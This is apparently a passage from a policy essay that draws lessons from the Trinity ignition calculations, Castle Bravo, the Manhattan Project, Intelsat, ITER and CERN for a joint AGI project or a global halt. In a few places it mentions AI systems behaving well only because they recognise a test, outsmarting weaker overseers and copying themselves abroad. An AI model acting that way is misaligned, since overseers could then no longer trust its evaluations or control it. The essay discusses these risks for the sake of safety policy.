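To estimate the gain, they needed to know how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would fuse, which nobody had measured. In their most pessimistic calculation, they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and ignored the electric repulsion that usually keeps nuclei apart. They also assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of a reaction that produces magnesium and helium, although some reactions would release less. Later experiments suggest that nitrogen nuclei fuse at most half as readily as they assumed.

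The energy losses were easier to calculate. In air this hot, electrons break away from their nuclei. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons, which give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them. Air is very transparent to this radiation, so most of it would escape and the air would cool.

The three physicists called the ratio of energy losses to energy gains the safety factor. If it is above 1, the reaction dies out. It was in the thousands at lower temperatures but fell as the air grew hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV (more than a hundred billion degrees). In their summary, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they wrote that the losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". With the fusion rate that later experiments support, the minimum would be at least 3.2.

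No bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV to ignite the atmosphere, so humanity's survival did not depend on the thin safety factor of 1.6 alone. The helium nuclei from each fusion would travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so they would carry most of it out of any much smaller fireball. To heat a sphere of air of that radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to split every nucleus in well over a thousand tonnes of material and put all the energy into the air. Konopinski and colleagues thought at most 1% of a bomb's energy might be available for this. On that basis, Trinity had about a hundred-millionth of the energy it would have needed.

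They also expected the air to lose energy even faster if the hot region grew, because more of the escaping radiation would collide with electrons and carry away some of their energy through inverse Compton scattering.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever their knowledge was uncertain. They concluded that it was "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but they could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". They warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They wanted more work on the question because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

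That work eventually removed most of the doubt. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that no explosion could ignite the Earth's air or oceans. Igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and even then a bomb of 20 million megatons.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, that Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was more than three in a million. The calculations, she wrote, had put it slightly lower. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths.

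The number probably did not come from any real calculation. A safety factor is a ratio of energies, and it gives no probability without an estimate of how likely each assumption is to be wrong, which Konopinski and colleagues did not make. Bethe said that Buck, who had no scientific training, had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and that ignition was "simply impossible". In his 1991 interview, Bethe added that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, but a 2025 paper co-written by the physicist Max Tegmark gives it as three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high.

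Nautilus doubts how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. That makes the number less credible but supports the rest of the story. Compton said he thought it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. So he seems to have believed that some level of danger would justify giving up the bomb, even if Germany might build one.

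Bethe's certainty may have grown with time. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time. A scientist may say "extremely unlikely" out of caution, so this is weak evidence that he had doubts. But officials who had to rely on his word would have learned little from that phrase about how much risk remained.

### Who checked the answer

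Very few people were in a position to object, because secrecy kept the calculations from outside reviewers, and LA-602 remained classified until 1973. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with investigating Teller's concern when other teams might have dismissed it, but points out that their work received less external review than an ordinary academic paper. They also wanted the bomb for their country, which could have made them too ready to believe it was safe. Compton and Oppenheimer decided to continue while the physicists worked out the risk, and Ord questions whether a handful of scientists, or even a single nation, had the right to make that choice for everyone.

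The physicist Percy Bridgman, an outsider, did object before the next tests, in 1946, one of which would take place under water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but wrote to Bethe that the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He mainly feared that the public would turn against science if it learned how thin the evidence was. The letter reached the general in charge of the bomb project, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

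Ord thinks the project could have asked a second group of physicists to analyse the problem independently, and a "red team" to make the strongest case against proceeding. A joint AGI project could do both, and could draw its reviewers from many countries. But it would have a strong reason to keep its models secret, which would limit how many people could check its conclusions.

If Teller had been right, stopping the American project alone would not have removed the danger, because a German bomb would also have ignited the atmosphere. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could run on without end and getting no final answer. If the danger had been real, both countries would have had to agree to stop, and supporters of a halt now want that kind of agreement for AI.

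### Castle Bravo and flawed arguments

Los Alamos made a serious mistake in a similar calculation eight years after LA-602. On 1 March 1954 it tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb that used lithium as its main fuel. The designers expected only one form of the metal, lithium-6, to contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 also reacted and produced more of the energy than lithium-6 did. The yield was 15 megatons, while the predicted range was 4 to 8. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

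Ord finds this worrying because the designers had spent much longer on the problem than the physicists of 1942, and knew more about fusion. Yet a mistake of the same size would not have made Trinity dangerous. If Konopinski and colleagues had overlooked a reaction that made the energy gain 2.5 times as large, the safety factor at the most dangerous temperature would have been 0.64 instead of 1.6, and air that hot would have kept burning. But Trinity was far too weak to heat enough air to that temperature. At lower temperatures, where energy losses were thousands of times the gains, a factor of 2.5 would have made no difference. The physicists had more than one argument for safety, and each would have had to fail badly for the atmosphere to ignite.

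Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a single argument offers less protection than its conclusion suggests. A calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument is sound. The overall risk is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If the first term is tiny, the second can make up nearly all the risk. The first row of the table is an example from Ord and colleagues. The other rows use invented values for the chance of a flaw and the danger if there is a flaw.

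| Case | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord and colleagues' example | 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | about 1 in a million |
| Buck's figure for the bomb | 3 in a million | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| An AGI project that expects to succeed | 0.1% | 20% | 50% | about 10% |

Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Brookhaven National Laboratory ran a particle collider for five years before Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument that it could not destroy the Earth. The argument relied partly on the Earth's long survival, but nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's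 destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument and still found the risk minute.

Confident experts can forget that the chance of a flaw in their argument is much larger than the risk they have calculated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics might imply a number that small, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify so much confidence.

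Ord and colleagues argue that the formula does not forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that it is safe. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, they say, so not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. The bomb needed a proper check because Teller had identified a plausible way for it to destroy the world. There is also a plausible way for AGI to do so.

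The table also shows that the overall risk depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is wrong. The air would probably not have burned even if Bethe had made a mistake, because a random error is unlikely to hide a danger that large. For people who expect alignment to be hard, the chance of disaster after a mistake in building a superintelligence might be 50% or more. At 50%, the AGI project's overall risk would still be about 1.1% even if reviewers reduced the chance of a flaw from 20% to 2%. To lower the overall risk to three in a million, they would have to reduce the chance of a flaw to less than six in a million.

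### Whether anyone could do the same for alignment

Tegmark's paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposes estimating the probability that humans would lose control of a superintelligence. It calls this probability the "Compton constant", though it acknowledges that the story about Compton is apocryphal. A government could ask for this estimate. To produce it, researchers would need to measure how often stronger AI systems beat the weaker ones overseeing them, in much more realistic settings than they have used so far. They would also need to know how often developers would take the risk.

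Even a good estimate of this kind would be weaker evidence than LA-602. The physicists compared energy gains with energy losses, which follow the same laws in a laboratory as in a fireball. There is no known law of this kind for predicting how a superintelligence would behave, so researchers would have to extrapolate from weaker systems. Nitrogen also reacts the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a capable AI might behave well because it recognised a test.

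The nearest equivalent to LA-602 in AI is a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers have outlined one for deploying a powerful, possibly misaligned AI, with safeguards meant to hold even if the AI tries to get round them. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated a safety case of this kind. There is also no documented case of a frontier company using, in production, the methods researchers have proposed for overseeing AI systems more capable than their overseers.

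Developers can sometimes make a simpler argument, that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe whatever it tries to do. The strongest part of the case for the Trinity test was similarly that the bomb had too little energy to ignite the atmosphere, however readily nitrogen fused. This argument might justify a joint project's early steps, but it would no longer hold as the project approached superintelligence, when developers would need it most.

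If a joint project could make an argument as strong as the one for Trinity, with several independent reasons for safety and a wide margin in each, the case for letting it proceed would be very good. Without such an argument, its board would be relying on expert opinion. Many experts put the risk at 10% or more, which is over 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

How the physicists got their evidence doesn't clearly favour either camp. They could learn that the atmosphere was safe without exploding a bomb, by measuring nuclear reactions in small, harmless experiments and calculating the rest. If alignment researchers could learn what they need from today's models, a halt would give them time to do so. Supporters of a joint project doubt that they could. Teller's letter to Fermi gives these supporters some support, because he thought the physicists had less need to extrapolate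 after Trinity, though that test would have killed everyone if the physicists had been wrong about the atmosphere.

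## What earlier joint projects show

A joint AGI project would have to keep making safe decisions for years under several governments, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos had to answer one safety question before one test. Supporters of a joint project need it to end the race, keep its monopoly, share control among its members, and stop if its work becomes too dangerous. Scholars usually compare it with the Manhattan Project or CERN, according to Forethought, which thinks Intelsat deserves more attention. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, is another useful comparison because its members include China, Russia and the United States.

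| Project | Did it end a race? | Did it keep a monopoly? | Did it share control? | Did it stop itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No, a nuclear arms race followed | For four years | With Britain, during the war | No |
| Intelsat | It kept most rivals from starting | Nearly, for over a decade | Yes, more equally after 1973 | It never had a reason to |
| ITER | There was no race to end | No | Yes | A regulator stopped it |
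| CERN | No | No | Yes | Only for repairs and upgrades |

### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

A badly run committee oversaw the American bomb programme for its first three years, with a total budget of $15 million. In September 1942 the government gave the programme top priority and put General Leslie Groves in charge. Over the next three years the programme spent more than 100 times as much, according to Ord, and at its peak it employed about one American in a thousand. It delivered a working bomb six and a half years after the discovery of fission. A joint AGI project that worked this well would alarm people who expect alignment to be hard, because they want a monopoly so that the project can go slowly, and Groves used every resource he had to go faster.

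Many of the scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Germany had decided against a large programme in 1942, so for three years the Americans were racing a rival that had dropped out. They learned this only towards the end of 1944. Ord thinks it was reasonable to race given what they knew, though signs of the American work slightly sped up the German programme.

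Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that Groves had already shocked him in March 1944 by saying over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Ord reports that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on it. Others may have left for moral reasons without this being known, since Rotblat himself had to hide his motive. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss it, and the official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. The secrecy also meant that his departure could not persuade anyone else to leave.

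Rotblat said the most common reason his colleagues gave for staying on the Manhattan Project was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or worried about their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was recalling this forty years later, but curiosity and ambition would presumably keep people in an AGI project too.

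Officials had their own reasons to continue. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb before Japan had been told the full terms of surrender and had a chance to accept them. The petition never reached Truman, and Groves fired many of the signers. Robert Oppenheimer later said that the laboratory had never worked harder than in the months after Germany surrendered.

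The Manhattan Project is weak evidence about a project whose treaty would require caution, because it was building a weapon during a war and nobody had designed it to stop. But it shows that a project can continue after its original purpose is gone. Governments might set up a joint AGI project because they feared one another's programmes. Once they had all joined, that fear would be gone, but the project would still have its budget, staff and unfinished model.

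### What spies took

Security officers kept the bomb secret from Germany and Japan, but not from the Soviet Union. Three Soviet spies, Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, worked at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about each other, according to the US Department of Energy's history *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. Secrecy also gave the Soviets a clue when a young physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that American and British papers on fission had stopped appearing. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942.

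The Manhattan Project's security officers thought they were succeeding. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) reports that the project's internal history, written in 1944, credited prompt action with stopping any substantial amount of information from getting out. Over the whole project, the officers handled more than 1,500 leaks of classified information and about 100 cases of suspected espionage, according to *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (FAS, 2014). Security staff on a joint AGI project could likewise catch many people and still miss the most important spies.

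The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, using a design almost identical to the one tested at Trinity. OSTI estimates that spying saved it at least 12 to 18 months. Even with the plans, the Soviets needed uranium, reactors and four years of work. Someone who stole the weights of a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it, far fewer than training it takes. The theft could therefore end an AGI project's monopoly within days, unless the ban on outside development also kept large stocks of chips out of the thief's hands.

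Ord expects a group's key ideas to leak to rivals within about two months to two years, even if its security is as good as Los Alamos's. He concludes that researchers can't leave safety work until just before AI reaches general intelligence, because by then their lead would give them almost no time for it. This is a problem for MacAskill's design, in which the project moves fast at the start and relies on its lead to allow pauses near the end.

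### How Britain lost its share

Britain decided to build an atomic bomb before the United States did. In 1941 its scientists were ahead, and the government showed no enthusiasm when Roosevelt proposed a joint project, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, had warned that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". The Americans had overtaken Britain and were now reluctant to share.

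Churchill and Roosevelt settled the terms of cooperation on the atomic bomb in August 1943. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work. In return, Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefits it would receive after the war. In July 1945, Britain consented to the bombing of Japan, as the agreement required.

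The partnership hardly outlasted the war. A State Department paper records that Roosevelt promised Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. But Brown says Roosevelt never told anyone in his government about it. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers promised "full and effective co-operation", and by the following April officials were asking what the phrase meant. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which made passing on restricted atomic information, civilian or military, punishable by death. The American government treated the act as replacing its wartime agreements. The congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy learned of Britain's veto only afterwards.

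In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb of their own, and Britain tested one in 1952. Between those dates it gave up its veto in exchange for some technical information. Talks on closer cooperation collapsed in 1950, when Fuchs, who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, confessed to spying. The two countries restored full nuclear cooperation only in 1958, after the Soviet Sputnik launches had frightened American officials and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

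The McMahon Act may not have been the only reason Britain built a bomb. British officials began planning to produce plutonium in September 1945, almost a year before the act. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had argued in 1941 that he would not want to be completely at a neighbour's mercy, however much he trusted him. Some members of a joint AGI project would probably feel the same way, and might keep a small programme at home in case their partners let them down.

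Britain's rights existed only on paper, and the most useful thing it controlled was uranium. It received half of the ore shipped from the Congo while the American programme was critically short, and in the later negotiations it let the Americans have more. The Netherlands and Taiwan now have similar leverage over the United States, because American AI companies depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for their chips. Forethought warns that this could change if the United States builds its own chip industry or owns enough chips to develop AGI. Partners in a joint project should therefore insist on the kill switches and divided weights while the United States still needs their chips, and before handing any over.

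An American law could end a halt just as easily, but the United States would then have to start building AGI. A government that expelled its partners from an advanced joint project might already have it.

### Intelsat's temporary monopoly

Intelsat is a more encouraging example of American leadership. Congress authorised a global satellite system in August 1962, and the founding members signed their first agreements two years later. The American share of the votes started at 60.1%, and the rules for admitting new members ensured that it would never fall below 50.5%. But these first agreements were interim, and they obliged the United States to negotiate a more permanent settlement. The definitive agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%, created a procedure for members to set up separate regional systems, and took the management of the global system away from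 COMSAT, the American company that had been running it.

The United States kept its promise to give up control of Intelsat, but it lost little by doing so. It wanted developing countries to see the system as a shared achievement. It also cared most about the early decisions, such as which kind of satellite to use, and Intelsat had made those by 1973.

A joint AGI project on the same terms as Intelsat would be much riskier for its junior members. The United States held its majority in Intelsat for more than eight years. If the AGI project built a superintelligence within a similar period, one country could outvote the rest on the most important decision. Nobody could then force that country to share control as it had promised.

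Intelsat had a near-monopoly of international satellite communications for over a decade. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. From 1965 an American directive banned launches of other communications satellites from the United States, and no other Western country had a suitable rocket. The Soviet Union set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

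Controlling the rockets worked only until other countries built their own. When France and Germany needed a launch for their Symphonie satellite in 1974, the United States agreed on condition that they use the satellite only for experiments. This helped convince Europeans that they needed their own launcher, and the first Ariane rocket flew in 1979. Controls on AI chips could have the same effect, since a country that can't buy chips has a stronger reason to learn to make them.

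Intelsat's members also stopped wanting the monopoly. Canada launched a domestic satellite in 1972, the United States followed in 1974, and a regional European system began operating in the early 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat in 1984. Fibre-optic cables then took much of its telephone business, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less use for the goodwill. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its monopoly ended because its most powerful member decided that competition was better, not because any country cheated. If alignment takes decades, a joint AGI project would need its members to resist that conclusion for much longer, while companies assured them that AGI was now safe enough to sell.

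### Whether it would help to be as slow as ITER

ITER's seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. Mikhail Gorbachev suggested the collaboration to Ronald Reagan in 1985, and the members signed the treaty in 2006. The EU pays almost half the construction cost and the others about 9% each, mostly by making parts, because every member wants its own industry to learn to make them. Russia kept delivering components after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. This record offers some hope that the United States and China could join the same AGI project.

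ITER is also years late. In 2006 its members expected to switch the reactor on in 2016, after spending about €5 billion on construction. Under the schedule its managers presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034, and the reactor will run on its intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, from 2039. They said this would add about €5 billion to a cost that outside estimates already put at around €20 billion. Nobody knows the exact total, because each member pays for its own parts.

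A delay like ITER's would be a failure for most projects, but it might save lives if the project were building AGI. Suppose the project's members expected to build AGI in 10 years, and solving alignment would take 30. If the project slipped as badly as ITER, it would take 28 years, which would give researchers almost enough time.

This works only if alignment research does not slow down too. If the same bureaucracy ran both AGI and alignment research and delayed them equally, AGI would still take 28 years, but alignment would take 84, and the gap between them would grow from 20 years to 56. A slow project is therefore useful when most alignment research happens elsewhere, in universities or small institutes that don't have to wait for the project's committees. It would be useless or even harmful if researchers needed the project's models and had to wait years for access.

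ITER was also delayed for reasons other than caution. Its members' factories made large parts that didn't fit together properly, and engineers spent years on repairs. Delays like these reveal very little about whether a project's goal is safe, and managers may cut corners to make up time. No one has forbidden private companies to build fusion reactors, and several now hope to generate useful power before ITER does. If a joint AGI project were this slow and the ban on outsiders failed, a less careful developer would probably build AGI first.

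ITER had to stop work once on safety grounds, when the French nuclear regulator refused in early 2022 to let it start welding the reactor vessel together, partly because sections of the vessel were out of shape. Engineers later found cracks in some cooling pipes and had to remove a section they had already installed. The treaty obliges ITER to obey French nuclear safety law, so seven of the world's largest powers had to satisfy one national agency that had no share in the project.

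This is a good precedent for a separate safety body with the power to refuse a training run. But the agency belonged to the reactor's host country. In MacAskill's design, the equivalent regulator for half of the data centres would be American, and the American government would be the project's largest shareholder. It might be safer to put the project in a country with a strong regulator and a small share in it.

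### CERN and the collider that might have destroyed the Earth

CERN's members have cooperated since 1954, and they have had little reason to cheat. Each has one vote, although the richer ones pay more. The laboratory does no military work and publishes its results, so no government could gain much by seizing it or by running a secret rival. It gave away its most commercially valuable invention, the World Wide Web, in 1993. The United States ran competing accelerators for decades without harm to either side. CERN is therefore good evidence that governments can share an expensive laboratory for a long time, but not that they could share one whose product might let its owner rule the world.

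CERN's safety reviews are more relevant. Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, some people feared that it might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth, or hypothetical particles called strangelets that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Physics World reported that two critics sued in Hawaii to stop the collider. A group of scientists whom CERN describes as independent had studied these risks in 2003 and found no danger. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues updated that study in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) and agreed with it. Four of the five worked in CERN's own theory division.

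CERN's governing council then asked its Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 scientists from outside the laboratory, for a second opinion. Five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the review in detail, and CERN (2008) reported that the full committee unanimously supported their findings.

The main argument was that similar collisions already happen naturally. Cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy than the collider could produce, and the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* puts the number of these collisions at about 100,000 times the total planned for the machine. The argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore looked at white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop even fast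 black holes. These stars have survived for billions of years, so such black holes either don't form or don't do any harm on that timescale.

The safety review of CERN's Large Hadron Collider was much better than the one at Los Alamos, because anyone could read the argument and look for mistakes. But the reviewers were physicists, whose field had been waiting for the collider since the project began in 1994. The final review appeared in a journal five days before the first beam, when CERN had already spent billions. CERN's director general dismissed any suggestion of risk as "pure fiction", which suggests he was unlikely to change his mind.

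A joint AGI project could copy much of the procedure, ideally including some reviewers who would be happy to see the project cancelled, though secrecy would limit what it could publish. The argument would not apply, because no superintelligence has ever occurred in nature for us to observe.

CERN has been willing to switch its machines off. In 2000 it closed a collider even though some physicists thought they were seeing the first signs of the Higgs boson and asked for more time, but it did so to make room for a more powerful one, the Large Hadron Collider. Nine days after the new collider's first beam, a faulty electrical connection badly damaged part of it. CERN took more than a year to repair it, then ran it at little more than half its intended energy until engineers had strengthened the other connections, even though an American laboratory was also looking for the Higgs. It was easier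 for CERN to be patient because rushing could have damaged its own machine.

### How far the comparisons reach

Four famous projects are a small and biased sample. All of them got started, whereas many proposed international projects never do. For hard alignment, the most important question is whether a project would give up its goal if it had a strong reason to. Only the Manhattan Project had a strong moral reason to stop, so the sample offers one case, and it took place during a world war.

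None of the four projects built anything that could act against its makers or copy itself onto another country's computers. When they went wrong, the cause was a spy, a politician, a badly made part or a mistaken calculation. An AGI project could have all of these problems and could also produce a misaligned system, and these cases offer no guidance on that risk.

Earlier joint projects are a better guide to how people behave. Partners would still worry about a powerful host, and governments would still be reluctant to abandon something they had paid for. But even this would change as AI systems did more of the research. The Manhattan Project employed around 125,000 people at its peak. An AGI project that automated its own work might eventually need only a few hundred, so there would be fewer people to bribe or recruit as spies. There would also be fewer who could object, and one resignation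 would hardly affect the project.

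## States that stay outside or cheat

A joint AGI project and a global halt are both more vulnerable to states staying outside than CERN or ITER were, because one capable state, most obviously China, could build what the others had promised not to. CERN lost little when the United States ran competing accelerators, and planning for ITER continued without the United States for a few years around 2000. A joint AGI project could also start without China, though it would then be in a race, but a halt without China would do little to stop AGI development. Either agreement could also fail if a government signed it but secretly continued its own work.

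### What China would get for joining

Under Forethought's draft treaty, a country outside the project is "in good standing" if it doesn't train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, launch cyberattacks against members or take other aggressive action against them. In return it gets a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and the right to trade in AI-related products. Members also promise to give it a fair share of newly valuable resources and not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. MacAskill wants outsiders to benefit so that they have less reason to steal models, race or threaten war. Countries that break the conditions lose all these benefits, and he suggests that chipmaking countries could also agree not to supply them.

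The profit share would be small for a country of China's size. The treaty sets aside 10% of the project's equity for all countries in good standing, half of it divided equally and half by population. China has about a sixth of the world's people, so it would get roughly 1% of the total. If it joined as a member, it could buy frontier chips and more equity. But even if it bought all the equity offered to later investors, it could not block a major decision that the founders all voted for.

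China would also have to trust the promise about its sovereignty, because later members would not get the founders' kill switches or parts of the encrypted weights. If the project built a superintelligence and broke that promise, China could not stop it. The United States could offer China the same safeguards the founders have, but a president who refused to have China as a founder might refuse that too.

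The penalty of losing AI-related trade is weakest when China has to decide. It would be ruinous once AGI made much of what the world buys, but by then the race would be over. The United States already keeps its best chips from China. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese firms can buy under licence, and they have ordered few while they try to develop their own.

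China could also retaliate. Its controls on exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets, are suspended only until 10 January 2027. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) reports that China will require licences from 29 December to export some walking robots and their parts, and that restrictions on certain AI products will follow.

### If China refused

MacAskill accepts that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. The project would then be racing a hostile bloc, and its lead would be the only time it had for alignment work.

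That lead might be short. In 2025 MIRI estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. In 2026 Anthropic described Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" in the intelligence of their models, although it thought democracies had a substantial lead in compute. That assessment gives no reason to assume the gap is much longer than six months.

MacAskill hopes to widen the lead with training runs three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a rival relying on better methods alone would need another one to two years to make up the difference. Together with the six months, the project would have a lead of about 18 months to two and a half years, or less if China also bought more chips. This would allow a few pauses of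 several months, but not decades of alignment research.

But the six-month figure may be too pessimistic about a pause. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. A Chinese company might catch up in six months but then take much longer to advance further, because it would have no one to follow.

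Fortune (2026) discussed reports that Chinese laboratories were covertly training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), and that DeepSeek had probably used restricted American chips. Fortune said this should reassure American companies, since laboratories that keep up by copying are less likely to overtake. The reports are also mildly encouraging for a halt, because it would produce no new frontier models to copy. A joint project that sold access to its models could still help its rival copy them. Kokotajlo now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

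### How a halt would deal with holdouts

MIRI's treaty depends on the United States and China both wanting it. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to bring in nearly every other state, using their political influence, offers of security, and access to AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. If that was not enough, the two countries would threaten economic sanctions. The coalition would also stop exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states outside it.

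Chip controls have leaked badly so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total AI compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. But China had no wish to enforce those controls. Under a joint halt, its government would help find the chips, and the remaining holdouts would mostly be countries with less money and weaker technology companies.

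If a state still tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then use any other means it had to disrupt the work. Scher and colleagues compare this to earlier interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Those interventions have a mixed record. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, although Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq responded with a secret weapons programme, whose full extent inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one.

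The threat of force is also much less credible against the United States and China, which would lead the coalition. Neither could bomb the other's data centres without risking nuclear war, so a threat that might deter a smaller state would not necessarily deter either of them. The AI Futures Project suggests putting new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, or giving each country kill switches for the other's, so that each could destroy the other's hardware without bloodshed if the deal broke down.

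MIRI's treaty would let existing chips keep running existing models, so a country would still have the means to violate it openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a country might break out before others could react. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of today's AI, and they rely on monitoring and a willingness to enforce the treaty to make up for the shorter warning.

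None of this helps much if China refuses to sign. The United States could pause alone and hope that China slowed down too, or it could give up on the halt. The members of a joint project could at least continue without China. But people who think present alignment methods would probably fail would see little advantage in that, because the project would be racing to build the AGI they fear.

### What a covert project could do

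A government might also sign and cheat. The AI Futures Project has studied this problem for *AI 2040*, its scenario of a slowdown led by the United States and China. One of its researchers has a median estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. The group thinks an American project could probably divert a similar share, though it has studied that case less closely. It also says that neither government may be likely to try.

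The main argument that such a project would be slow is that AI progress depends heavily on compute, and a covert project would have very little. One branch of the scenario gives the cheats the equivalent of 500,000 H100s at the start of 2029. The world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research, so legal researchers have about 200 times as much compute as covert ones. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's view that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace.

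Even so, another member of the group puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal's members, or comes close enough to force them to respond, at around 20%. A project with 0.5% of the compute could still compete because the scenario's plan makes nearly all AI research public, which would give the cheats most of the new methods. Both numbers are the judgments of people who favour the plan, and there is no track record of secret AGI projects to test them against.

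They also apply to a world in which legal AI keeps improving. A joint project that kept building more capable systems would have the same kind of advantage over a cheat. A halt would not, because the legal frontier would stand still and a covert project could take as long as it needed to pass it. At half their full speed, 500,000 H100s could do a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times MIRI's limit, in about seven weeks. Under a halt, it hardly matters how small the cheats' share of the world's chips is if it is enough to build something dangerous.

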